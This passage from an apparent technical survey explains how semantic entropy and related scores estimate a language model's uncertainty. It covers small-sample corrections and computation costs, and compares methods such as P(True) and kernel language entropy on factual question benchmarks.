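*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) adds that the score should match how the system picks its answer. Many systems sample one answer and show it, and under the same assumption as before, their risk is one minus the sum of the squared shares. This is 0.50 for the even split in the table and 0.60 for the five-way split, so the even split is safer, which matches the ranking by entropy. If a system instead shows the most common answer, the risks are 0.50 and 0.40, so the five-way split is safer.

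Entropy is more useful for deciding what to do about the question itself, such as whether to look up the answer. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of competing answers, which is 2.0 for the even split and 3.4 for the five-way split. Checking the candidates one by one takes more work for the five-way split, even though it has a clear favourite.

Neither entropy nor top-group share depends on which answer the user sees. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, point this out for a system that answers questions by querying a database. If four of five sampled answers agree, the entropy is the same whether the user sees one of the four or the fifth. They propose using the share of answers that agree with the one shown, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

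This correction seems sound in principle, but it made little difference in their tests with GPT-5.1. Entropy and the new share ranked answers almost equally well when both used the same rule for matching results, presumably because the shown answer belonged to the largest group most of the time.

How the system combined agreement with other checks mattered much more. The original product score took the lower of agreement and a checklist score, then averaged the result with other checks. The checklist score dropped to zero if the answer contained any unsupported claim. On Spider, a public set of database questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.566. Venkat and Anjali then made agreement the score and used the checks only to cap it, which raised the AUROC to 0.725. Agreement alone reached 0.749, but the difference from 0.725 is within the margin of error.

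### Scoring similarity instead of groups

All the scores so far treat two answers as either the same or different. Nikitin and colleagues object that this separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their alternative, kernel language entropy, starts from a table of similarities between the answers, with one row and one column for each. They scale the table so that its diagonal adds up to one, and take its von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

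VNE(K) = −Tr(K ln K) = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

K is the similarity matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to one, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. K must also be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, so that the eigenvalues can serve as probabilities.

Take the two dates from the BSkyB example and give them a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical. Dividing every entry by two makes the diagonal add up to one:

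| | "1 October 1998" | "1998" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "1 October 1998" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "1998" | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. With a similarity of zero, both eigenvalues would be 0.5 and the entropy would be 0.69, the same as for two separate groups. With a similarity of one, the eigenvalues would be 1 and 0, and the entropy would be zero, the same as for one group.

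Semantic entropy is the special case in which every similarity is zero or one. For the ten sotorasib answers, each matrix entry is 0.1 if the two answers share a group and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and seven zeros, which give a von Neumann entropy of 0.90. Nikitin and colleagues prove that such a matrix exists for any grouping. If "G12C" and "G12D" were instead half similar, the entries linking those two groups would be 0.05, and the entropy would fall to 0.79.

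To find the similarities, they run the entailment classifier on every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. They treat the resulting weights as links in a network, and compute the matrix from a formula for heat spreading along the links:

K = e^(−tL), scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one

L is the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each answer's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative of each link's weight elsewhere. t controls how far the heat spreads. A larger t makes answers connected through other answers more similar, and a very large t makes all the answers look alike, which brings the entropy close to zero. The method compares all pairs, so the order of the answers has no effect.

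This version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations. On Llama 2 70B Chat, it raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.76 on arithmetic word problems. The gains were clear for post-trained models but marginal for base models, which have learned only to predict text.

The models were old, but there is some newer evidence that graded similarity helps. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested EigV, an earlier score that also uses the eigenvalues of a similarity network, on Qwen and Gemma models from 2024 and 2025. With eight extra samples per question, EigV had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for all seven models on both sets of factual questions, by 0.025 on average. With sixteen extra samples, the average gap fell to 0.013.

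Partial similarity makes the grouping errors described earlier less severe but doesn't remove them. "Brain" and "central nervous system" may get the same similarity score as "1 October 1998" and "1998", although only the first difference matters to the question. The method then counts both pairs as slight disagreements, when it should count the first as a full disagreement and the second as none.

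Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let each answer belong partly to several groups and replace the von Neumann entropy with Rényi entropy:

H_α = ln(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

The setting α controls how much rare meanings count. Applied to the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula connects the simpler scores:

| α | Rényi entropy | What it depends on |
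| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.10 | number of groups |
| approaching 1 | 0.90 | semantic entropy |
| 2 | 0.78 | chance that two random answers agree |
| approaching infinity | 0.51 | top-group share |

Li and Du report more stable scores than earlier methods produce, especially with few samples. However, users have to choose α, which again means choosing between the whole spread of answers and the leading one.

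A confidence estimate can combine several scores. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses semantic entropy, von Neumann entropy and several others together, on the grounds that they all come from the same table of entailment judgments and require little extra computation once the software has produced that table.

### Letting the model choose among its own answers

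Clustered self-assessment, Cao and colleagues' own method, uses the groups in a different way. The model first answers the question at temperature 0, and then a few more times at a temperature of 0.5. The software groups the answers by meaning and turns the groups into a multiple-choice question, with one option for each group and a last option, "None of the above". The model then answers this question. The confidence score is the probability it gives to the letter of its original answer:

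S = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_a is the model's raw output for that letter, and the sum runs over the raw outputs z_v for every token in the vocabulary.

For sotorasib, the options would be "G12C", "G12D", "EGFR" and "None of the above". The question doesn't include the group sizes, so it is the same whether the groups had six, three and one answers or four, three and three. The score can be low even when all the sampled answers agree, because the model can still choose "None of the above".

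Cao and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the seven models. Natural Questions is a set of real Google searches, and XSum tests one-sentence summaries of news articles.

| Method | Extra samples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustered self-assessment | 2 | 0.915–0.933 | 0.823–0.851 | – |
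| Clustered self-assessment | 8 | 0.924–0.940 | 0.821–0.853 | 0.713–0.806 |
| Semantic entropy | 8 | 0.817–0.851 | 0.708–0.812 | 0.563–0.707 |
| Semantic entropy | 16 | 0.845–0.875 | 0.710–0.829 | – |

On both sets of factual questions, the new method did better with two extra samples than semantic entropy did with sixteen, for every model. On TriviaQA, the plain probability of the model's own answer was a stronger competitor than semantic entropy, scoring 0.875 to 0.897 with no extra samples. With eight extra samples, the new method beat the best competing score for each model on TriviaQA by about 0.03 to 0.05.

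Grouping the answers by meaning and showing the model the alternatives both improve AUROC. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Natural Questions, AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.741 when every sampled answer became its own option, because the probability was then split among paraphrases of the same answer. It fell to 0.785 when the model judged its answer as true or false without seeing any alternatives. Reversing the order of the options had a smaller effect, lowering AUROC on Natural Questions by at most 0.009 for the Qwen models but by 0.024 for the largest Gemma model.

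The score is already a probability, so Cao and colleagues could also measure its Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always giving a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. On TriviaQA, clustered self-assessment scored 0.07 to 0.12, and semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, scored 0.09 to 0.16. Clustered self-assessment was better for every model, but the comparison favours it somewhat because rescaled semantic entropy is still not a probability.

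The method's main practical limitation is that it needs the probabilities of the option letters, which some companies don't release. Farquhar and colleagues faced the same problem when they wanted GPT-4's probability that a claim was true. They asked it ten times and used the fraction of "yes" answers. The same approach should work with option letters, but the extra queries would offset some of the benefit of drawing fewer samples.

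The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the experiment were base models, so the results are only weak evidence about the post-trained models that most people use. Venkat and Anjali provide some evidence on post-trained models. They asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that its database answer was right, without listing the alternatives. This estimate had mixed results on its own. Averaging it with the share of agreeing answers gave an AUROC of 0.837 on Spider, compared with 0.749 for agreement alone. The gain was smaller when they graded answers by comparing query results instead of using a language model.

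## How many answers to draw and what a small sample misses

Ten sampled answers are a small part of what a model could produce, so any uncertainty score computed from them is an estimate. The estimate depends on the sampling temperature, and it tends to be too low because rare meanings often don't appear in the sample.

### Choosing a temperature

Raising the temperature makes the sampled answers cover more of the possible meanings, but it also makes them less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues measured both effects on TriviaQA and found that semantic entropy predicted errors best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues later used temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-K at 50, and noticed that the details of sampling made little difference. One possible reason is that they graded a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1, so a higher temperature for the other ten couldn't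 make the graded answer worse. The models also differed, with base models in the 2023 study and post-trained ones in the 2024 study.

Many later studies copied the 2024 settings. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) say in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* that they didn't tune the temperatures because generating answers takes a lot of compute.

Temperature also changes the entropy being estimated. Suppose a single token determines whether the answer is "G12C", "G12D" or "EGFR", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The entropy is 0.90 at that temperature, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.04 at temperature 2. An entropy cut-off for refusing questions therefore stops working if the temperature changes.

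### What goes missing

If an alternative answer has probability 0.1, the chance that it is absent from n sampled answers is 0.9ⁿ. The entropy of n answers is at most ln n, which it reaches when they all differ.

| Answers drawn | Chance of missing the alternative | Highest possible entropy | Pairs to compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.61 | 4–10 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.30 | 9–45 |
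| 20 | 12% | 3.00 | 19–190 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 4.61 | 99–4,950 |

It takes 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the alternative at least once.

Ten equally likely meanings have an entropy of 2.30, but an estimate from five answers cannot exceed 1.61 and averages 1.35. With ten answers, the average estimate is still only 1.77, because they typically include six or seven of the ten meanings. The underestimate is smaller when there are few meanings. With the sotorasib probabilities above, the true entropy is 0.90, and the average estimate is 0.78 from ten answers and 0.67 from five.

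A small sample is most misleading when all its answers agree. If a model gives answers with the same meaning with probability 0.9, ten sampled answers will all agree 35% of the time. The estimated entropy is then zero, the same as for a model whose answers always agree.

McCabe and colleagues measured the bias from small samples on five post-trained models with up to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy is unknown for a real model, so they used semantic entropy from 100 answers as a stand-in. Discrete semantic entropy was too low on average at typical sample sizes, and the version that weights answers by their token probabilities was too low as well. Wrongly counting paraphrases as different meanings can raise the estimate.

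Even so, drawing ten answers remains common. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough, and *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten. To check claims in biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues drew only three new answers per question and added the original claim, but they averaged the entropy over several questions about each claim.

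### Estimating the unseen meanings

The simplest correction, Miller–Madow, adds (k − 1)/(2n) to the entropy, where k is the number of groups and n is the number of answers. For ten sotorasib answers split six, three and one, it raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.00. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions, where the letter of each answer determines its group.

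Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they failed to catch. One of their methods, the Chao–Shen estimator, works as follows for the same ten answers:

1. Count the meanings that came up exactly once. Here there is one, "EGFR".
2. Divide by the number of answers. The result, 0.1, estimates the total probability of all unseen meanings, a rule known as Good–Turing. The remaining 0.9 is the coverage, C.
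3. Multiply each observed share by the coverage, which gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09.
4. Divide each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in the sample at all.

H = −Σ C·pᵢ ln(C·pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C·pᵢ)ⁿ]

The last step gives more weight to the rare meanings in the sample to make up for the ones it missed. A meaning with probability 0.09 has only a 61% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of ten answers, so its contribution to the entropy is divided by 0.61, which increases it by a factor of 1.6. The corrected entropy is 1.06.

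If no meaning comes up exactly once, this method sets aside no probability for unseen meanings, so only the last step can still raise the entropy. If every meaning comes up exactly once, the coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine the method with EigV, the score based on a similarity network, which they use to estimate the number of meanings. Their hybrid normally takes whichever is larger, EigV or the number of observed groups divided by the Good–Turing coverage. When all the answers differ in meaning, it uses EigV alone. EigV can never exceed the number of answers, though, so in that case the hybrid's estimate can't exceed the number of meanings already observed.

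With ten answers, the hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it fell from 0.09–0.68 to 0.06–0.45. The correction can also overshoot. For three questions, Gemma 3 gave only two meanings in 100 answers, but the rare one appeared among the first ten, which made the hybrid estimate about ten times too high.

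*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the probability of the unseen meanings differently. It starts with a guess m for that probability, shrinks the observed shares to make room for it, and divides m equally among an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then uses this distribution to calculate how much probability a new sample of the same size would miss on average, and chooses the m that equals the result. For the ten sotorasib answers, assuming one unseen meaning, m is 0.081. Using it in place of Good–Turing's 0.1 gives an entropy of 1.05, almost the same as before. The difference is clearer when seven answers say "G12C" and three say "G12D". Good–Turing then assigns zero probability to unseen meanings, while SENECA assigns them about 3%.

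McCabe and Huang tested this on 72 artificial distributions, drawing ten samples from each. The table shows the range of root-mean-square errors across eight families of distribution.

| Method | 2–10 categories | 20–50 categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.33–0.37 | 0.81–1.39 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.25–0.33 | 0.57–0.74 |
| SENECA | 0.25–0.33 | 0.49–0.60 |

SENECA's advantage over Chao–Shen therefore appears only when there are more categories than samples, and most factual questions probably don't have 20 plausible answers.

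The advantage almost disappeared when McCabe and Huang used the estimates to detect wrong answers from five language models. SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected estimators had higher AUROCs than semantic entropy, but their AUROCs differed by at most about 0.00055. A more accurate entropy estimate can raise AUROC only if it changes how the questions are ranked, and a correction based only on the number of answers in each group can't separate questions with the same group sizes. Accuracy matters more when a system compares entropy with a fixed cut-off, or when some questions get more samples than others.

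*Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) also combines Good–Turing with a similarity network, but weights the two according to estimated coverage. Most of its gains came at the smallest sample sizes.

Miller–Madow, Chao–Shen and SENECA all leave the entropy estimate at zero when all the sampled answers mean the same thing. The counts then give no evidence of other meanings, so detecting one requires other information.

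### Adding prior knowledge and token probabilities

Ciosek and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of possible distributions and update their plausibility as answers arrive. For K possible meanings, their initial belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which in effect gives each meaning α imaginary answers before sampling starts. If cⱼ of N sampled answers have meaning j, the expected entropy is

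E[H] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + cⱼ)/(Kα + N)] ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. With three possible meanings and α = 1, the expected entropy is 0.83 before any answers, 0.78 after two matching answers and 0.47 after ten. Agreement thus lowers the estimate gradually, whereas discrete semantic entropy is already zero after two matching answers.

The full method adds three things:

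- **Token probabilities.** A meaning must be at least as probable as all the distinct sampled strings that express it. If the string "G12C" has probability 0.8, the method rules out every distribution that gives this meaning less. This makes even one answer informative, since a string with a probability near one implies an entropy near zero.
- **An unknown number of meanings.** The method averages over different values of K, using frequencies from 200 training questions.
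- **A stopping rule.** The software draws answers until the variance of its entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit, so easy questions get fewer answers. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

The method needed about six answers to reach the AUROC that the 2024 approach reached with ten (59% as many). The researchers also tested fixed sample sizes on Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and a Mistral model from January 2025, with four question sets. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the method's AUROC was higher than that of discrete semantic entropy by 0.07 with two answers, but by only 0.016 with five. Discrete semantic entropy has only two possible values when there are two answers, because they either agree or don't, so much of the method's gain at that size may come from breaking ties. For Mistral, the adaptive version needed at least three answers on average to beat simpler scores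 such as the probability of the answer itself.

*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the probability that renormalising discards. Its example asks for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial". Of five sampled answers, two name George VI, and the others are "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. The answers' probabilities total 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in another, where each is half as large. Semantic entropy is 1.07 in both, because renormalising gives each answer the same share in the two scenarios.

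Their method uses evidence theory, which can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members:

1. Each observed meaning gets the total probability of its strings, without length normalisation.
2. A vague answer counts as a set. "Queen elizabeth" covers both Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth.
3. The leftover probability, 0.2 or 0.6, goes to the set of all possible meanings, since an unseen string could express either a new meaning or one already seen.
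4. The method divides each set's probability equally among its members and computes the entropy of the result.

The entropy is now 1.27 in the first scenario and 1.52 in the second. The method can also distinguish between cases in which all the sampled answers agree. Falcon 40B Instruct wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff, and correctly gave "albedo" as the term for how well a heavenly body reflects light. Semantic entropy was zero for both. The leftover probability was 0.202 for the wrong answer and 0.099 for the correct one, which gave evidential entropies of 0.33 and 0.20.

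Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues ran 40 experiments with five answers per question, and their method beat semantic entropy significantly more often than not. The gains were small. For Falcon 40B Instruct, AUROC rose by 0.010 to 0.018 across four question sets, which is less than the margin of error of each result. The method's advantage over kernel language entropy was not significant among post-trained models. All ten models tested (versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral 7B) date from before 2025.

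The method suits only short answers. Any particular wording of a long answer is so improbable that the probability left for unsampled answers is close to one, even when all the possible answers mean the same thing. Length normalisation can't fix this, because the normalised values don't sum to one across all possible answers, so subtracting the sampled ones from one doesn't give the unsampled probability.

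### Steering the samples towards other meanings

Another option is to search deliberately for answers with different meanings. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) start from one answer and change the word most likely to alter its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning much more than replacing "proposed" with "introduced".

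To find words whose replacement would change the answer's meaning, the software compares the answer with itself using an entailment classifier and calculates which changes would push the classifier's verdict towards contradiction. It scores each possible substitution on three things: how much the original token matters to the meaning, how well the new token would change that meaning, and how probable the new token is under the language model. It averages the three scores and makes the best substitution. The language model then keeps the text before the new token and writes a new ending after it. The software uses the next-best substitutions to produce further answers.

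Counting answers found this way fully would make the model look too uncertain, so the method weights each one by the model's probability for the substituted token. If that probability is 0.05, the answer counts one-twentieth as much as an ordinary one.

The researchers tested four OPT models, now several generations old, using ten answers per question. They also corrected the 2023 entropy formula, which had averaged over groups. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the models. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

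| Question set | Ordinary sampling, 2023 formula | Ordinary sampling, corrected formula | Diverse sampling, corrected formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 0.405–0.512 | 0.781–0.896 | 0.881–0.956 |
| CoQA | 0.717–0.745 | 0.744–0.767 | 0.744–0.768 |
| TriviaQA | 0.781–0.824 | 0.804–0.838 | 0.809–0.845 |

Diverse sampling clearly helped only on TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences, and correcting the formula helped more. On CoQA, ten steered answers formed 74% more meaning groups than ten ordinary ones, but AUROC hardly changed. Finding more meanings therefore isn't enough to improve error prediction, perhaps because the extra meanings were too improbable to matter. Diverse sampling also requires token probabilities and control over the model's output, which rules out many commercial models.

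### Learning entropy from an unreliable judge

The corrections so far take the meaning groups as given. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, ask how accurately anyone could estimate entropy when the judge that compares answers is barely better than chance. They assume that

- there are at most K meanings;
- the judge calls two answers equivalent with probability q + Δ if they share a meaning, and q if they don't;
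- q and Δ are known, and errors on different pairs are independent.

Entropy can still be estimated when the judge is too weak to group answers by meaning. Suppose the judge calls two answers equivalent 40% of the time when their meanings differ (q = 0.4) and 60% of the time when their meanings match (Δ = 0.2). If it calls 49.2% of all pairs equivalent, the chance that two answers really share a meaning is (0.492 − 0.4)/0.2, or 0.46. Meanings with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give this value, because 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Similar calculations give the chance that three or more answers all share a meaning. Together, these chances determine the probabilities of the meanings, and so the entropy.

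Yu and Liu prove that the difficulty of estimating the entropy depends on how many meanings may be rare. If none are, the best guaranteed squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N = nᴷΔ²ᴷ⁻², n is the number of answers and K is the number of possible meanings. If up to s meanings may be rare, with s at least two, the error shrinks only as 1/N^(1/s). With five possible meanings, doubling the number of answers makes N 32 times as large, so the error falls by a factor of about 32 if no meanings are rare, but only about 2.4 if four may be. Rare meanings make estimation harder because they add noticeably to the entropy but hardly change how often answers agree. For example, if a meaning has probability 0.01, two answers will share it in only about one pair in 10,000.

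These results describe large samples and ignore constant factors, so they don't give the error for ten answers. They also apply when nΔ² is close to zero. With ten answers, nΔ² reaches 1 when Δ is about 0.32, and the entailment classifiers in use probably have a higher Δ. The independence assumption is doubtful too, since a classifier that confuses "brain" with "central nervous system" will probably do so for every such pair. The theory suggests that a better judge helps more than extra answers. With five possible meanings, doubling Δ makes N 256 times as large.

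### What the extra answers cost

Sampling ten answers in addition to the one shown to the user takes eleven runs of the model. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* puts the overhead of semantic entropy at five to ten times the computation of a normal answer. If the model reasons at length before answering, each extra answer can require another chain of thought. Steered answers take less computation because they reuse the text before the substitution. Aichberger and colleagues report at least 15% fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary sampling on TruthfulQA, 21% fewer on TriviaQA and 33% fewer on CoQA.

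Doubling the number of answers doubles the computation needed to generate them but can roughly quadruple the number of comparisons. The extra comparisons hardly matter with a small classifier on a graphics processor, but a prompted language model may need 90 calls to group ten answers, far more than it took to generate them. Grouping also takes longer on slow hardware. McCabe and Huang used 30 to 35 hours of graphics-processor time for their language-model experiments, then spent about three days grouping the answers on an ordinary processor. The evidential method's grouping step can take time proportional to the cube of the number of answers, though this is negligible with five answers.

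Stopping early on easy questions leaves fewer answers to generate and compare, but most questions still need several runs. To reduce this computation, other researchers have tried to predict semantic entropy from a single run.

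## How well the score predicts errors in factual question answering

Sampling ten extra answers is worthwhile only if the resulting score detects wrong answers better than methods that need less computation. On factual questions, semantic entropy mostly reaches an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.85, well above chance but far from reliable. Some scores that need less computation come close, and the ranking of the scores depends partly on how researchers decide which answers are correct.

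### The founding experiments

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The models answered the TriviaQA questions from memory, with ten solved examples in the prompt, and the CoQA questions from a passage. The researchers sampled ten answers per question to compute the score. They then graded a separate answer for correctness, which they found by searching for high-probability text. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters.

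| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of questions answered correctly | 51% | 82% |
| Average number of meanings, correct answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, entropy by wording | 0.80 | 0.75 |

When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten sampled answers had about twice as many distinct meanings as when it got one right. But grouping by meaning raised AUROC by only 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on CoQA, perhaps because short answers have few paraphrases to merge. The token-handling bugs the group later reported may also have lowered the result.

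For the 2024 experiments, Farquhar and colleagues elicited longer answers by asking six post-trained models to reply in one brief but complete sentence. The models were three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. They were tested on 400 questions from each of five test sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SVAMP (elementary maths problems). The researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. GPT-4 marked each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

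They compared semantic entropy with three other scores:

- **Entropy by wording** includes a correction for answer length.
- **P(True)** is the probability that the model calls its own answer true when asked. The prompt lists the sampled answers and includes up to 20 solved examples.
- **A trained classifier** predicts whether the answer is right from the model's internal state. It learns from questions with marked answers.

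| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations of model and question set |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy by wording | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning now improved AUROC by 0.10, which fits the idea that grouping matters more when answers are full sentences, but the models, the entropy formula and the marking had also changed since 2023. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

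Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a main type of error in these models, because a classifier that can learn to detect both confabulations and consistent errors did worse than a score that detects only confabulations. This evidence is weak, since a simple classifier trained on 400 questions may be bad at detecting errors of any kind. All the models in both studies predate 2025.

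### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph makes many claims, and two versions of it may differ without conflicting. If a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. Comparing the versions would then measure the model's choice of topic instead of its uncertainty about the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by turning claims into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The procedure for each biography was:

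1. GPT-4 splits the text into separate factual claims, such as "She was born in Lyon."
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim would answer, such as "In which city was she born?"
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The software computes discrete semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

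The software gave a question the highest possible entropy if more than half of its answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". The researchers found that 45 of the 150 claims in the biographies were false.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but P(True) was slightly more accurate after the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. With so few false claims, an AUROC of about 0.75 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better. The procedure generates 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set. The main source of errors was the question-writing step, which produced some questions that did not address the main point of the claim.

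### Answer length and model size

Later comparisons included more of the cheap alternatives. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, tested about 30 scores on question answering, translation and summarisation. They measured how much each score improves the output when a system discards its least certain answers:

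PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

PRR is the prediction rejection ratio. Each A is the area under a curve of average quality against the share of answers discarded. A PRR of 1 means the score ranks answers for discarding in the best possible order, 0 means its order is no better than a random one, and a negative value means its order is worse than random.

The table shows PRR by output length in characters for the base models Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to the answer it gave. The degree-matrix score measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another, without sorting them into groups.

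| Characters | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix | P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.51 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.37 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

For very short answers, sequence probability beat semantic entropy and needed no extra samples. Semantic entropy did much better on outputs longer than 85 characters, but most of those were probably translations, summaries and worked maths solutions rather than factual answers. The degree-matrix score matched or beat semantic entropy at every length, which agrees with the results for kernel language entropy.

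Vashurin and colleagues also tested post-trained models, including GPT-4o-mini, using only the text they generated. On TriviaQA and CoQA, scores based on sampled answers clearly beat asking the model how confident it was, but on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, asking worked better. These models also date from 2024 or earlier.

More recently, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open-weight models on questions about images in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*. The models came from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows average AUROC by answer length and the number of times each method runs the model, including once for the answer itself.

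| Score | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence stated by the model | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy again had little advantage on short answers. In the two multiple-choice sets, ten sampled answers formed only 1.4 and 2.3 groups on average, so many questions had the same score. The highest entropy at any single token did slightly better with far less computation, but only when measured at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, its AUROC on short answers fell from 0.75 to 0.62. On long answers it was barely better than chance, since one uncertain token is weak evidence of whether a whole paragraph is right.

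The average AUROC of P(True) rose with model size, from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.75 for those with 26 billion or more. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues had already found that P(True) improved with size and suggested that it might become more competitive. In Seifi and colleagues' largest models, it had caught up with kernel language entropy while using less than a fifth of the computation. This weakens the case for sampling with large models whose token probabilities are available.

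Combining signals that take little compute worked best. Seifi and colleagues used token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. They also ran each question once more, telling the model to output "UNKNOWN" when uncertain, and flagged the answer if it did. This combination reached an AUROC of 0.79 with three runs of the model. However, the sentence-length results come from only 200 questions, and one of the two long-answer sets has only 60.

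### How the marking changes the ranking

Marking thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so researchers usually have software compare each answer with a reference answer. Many studies use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If these words make up a share P of the answer and a share R of the reference, the score is

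F = 2PR / (P + R)

Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if F was above 0.3. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", P is 1/6, R is 1 and F is 0.29, so the correct answer is marked wrong. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six words or more is marked wrong. If the reference is instead the full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and counts as correct.

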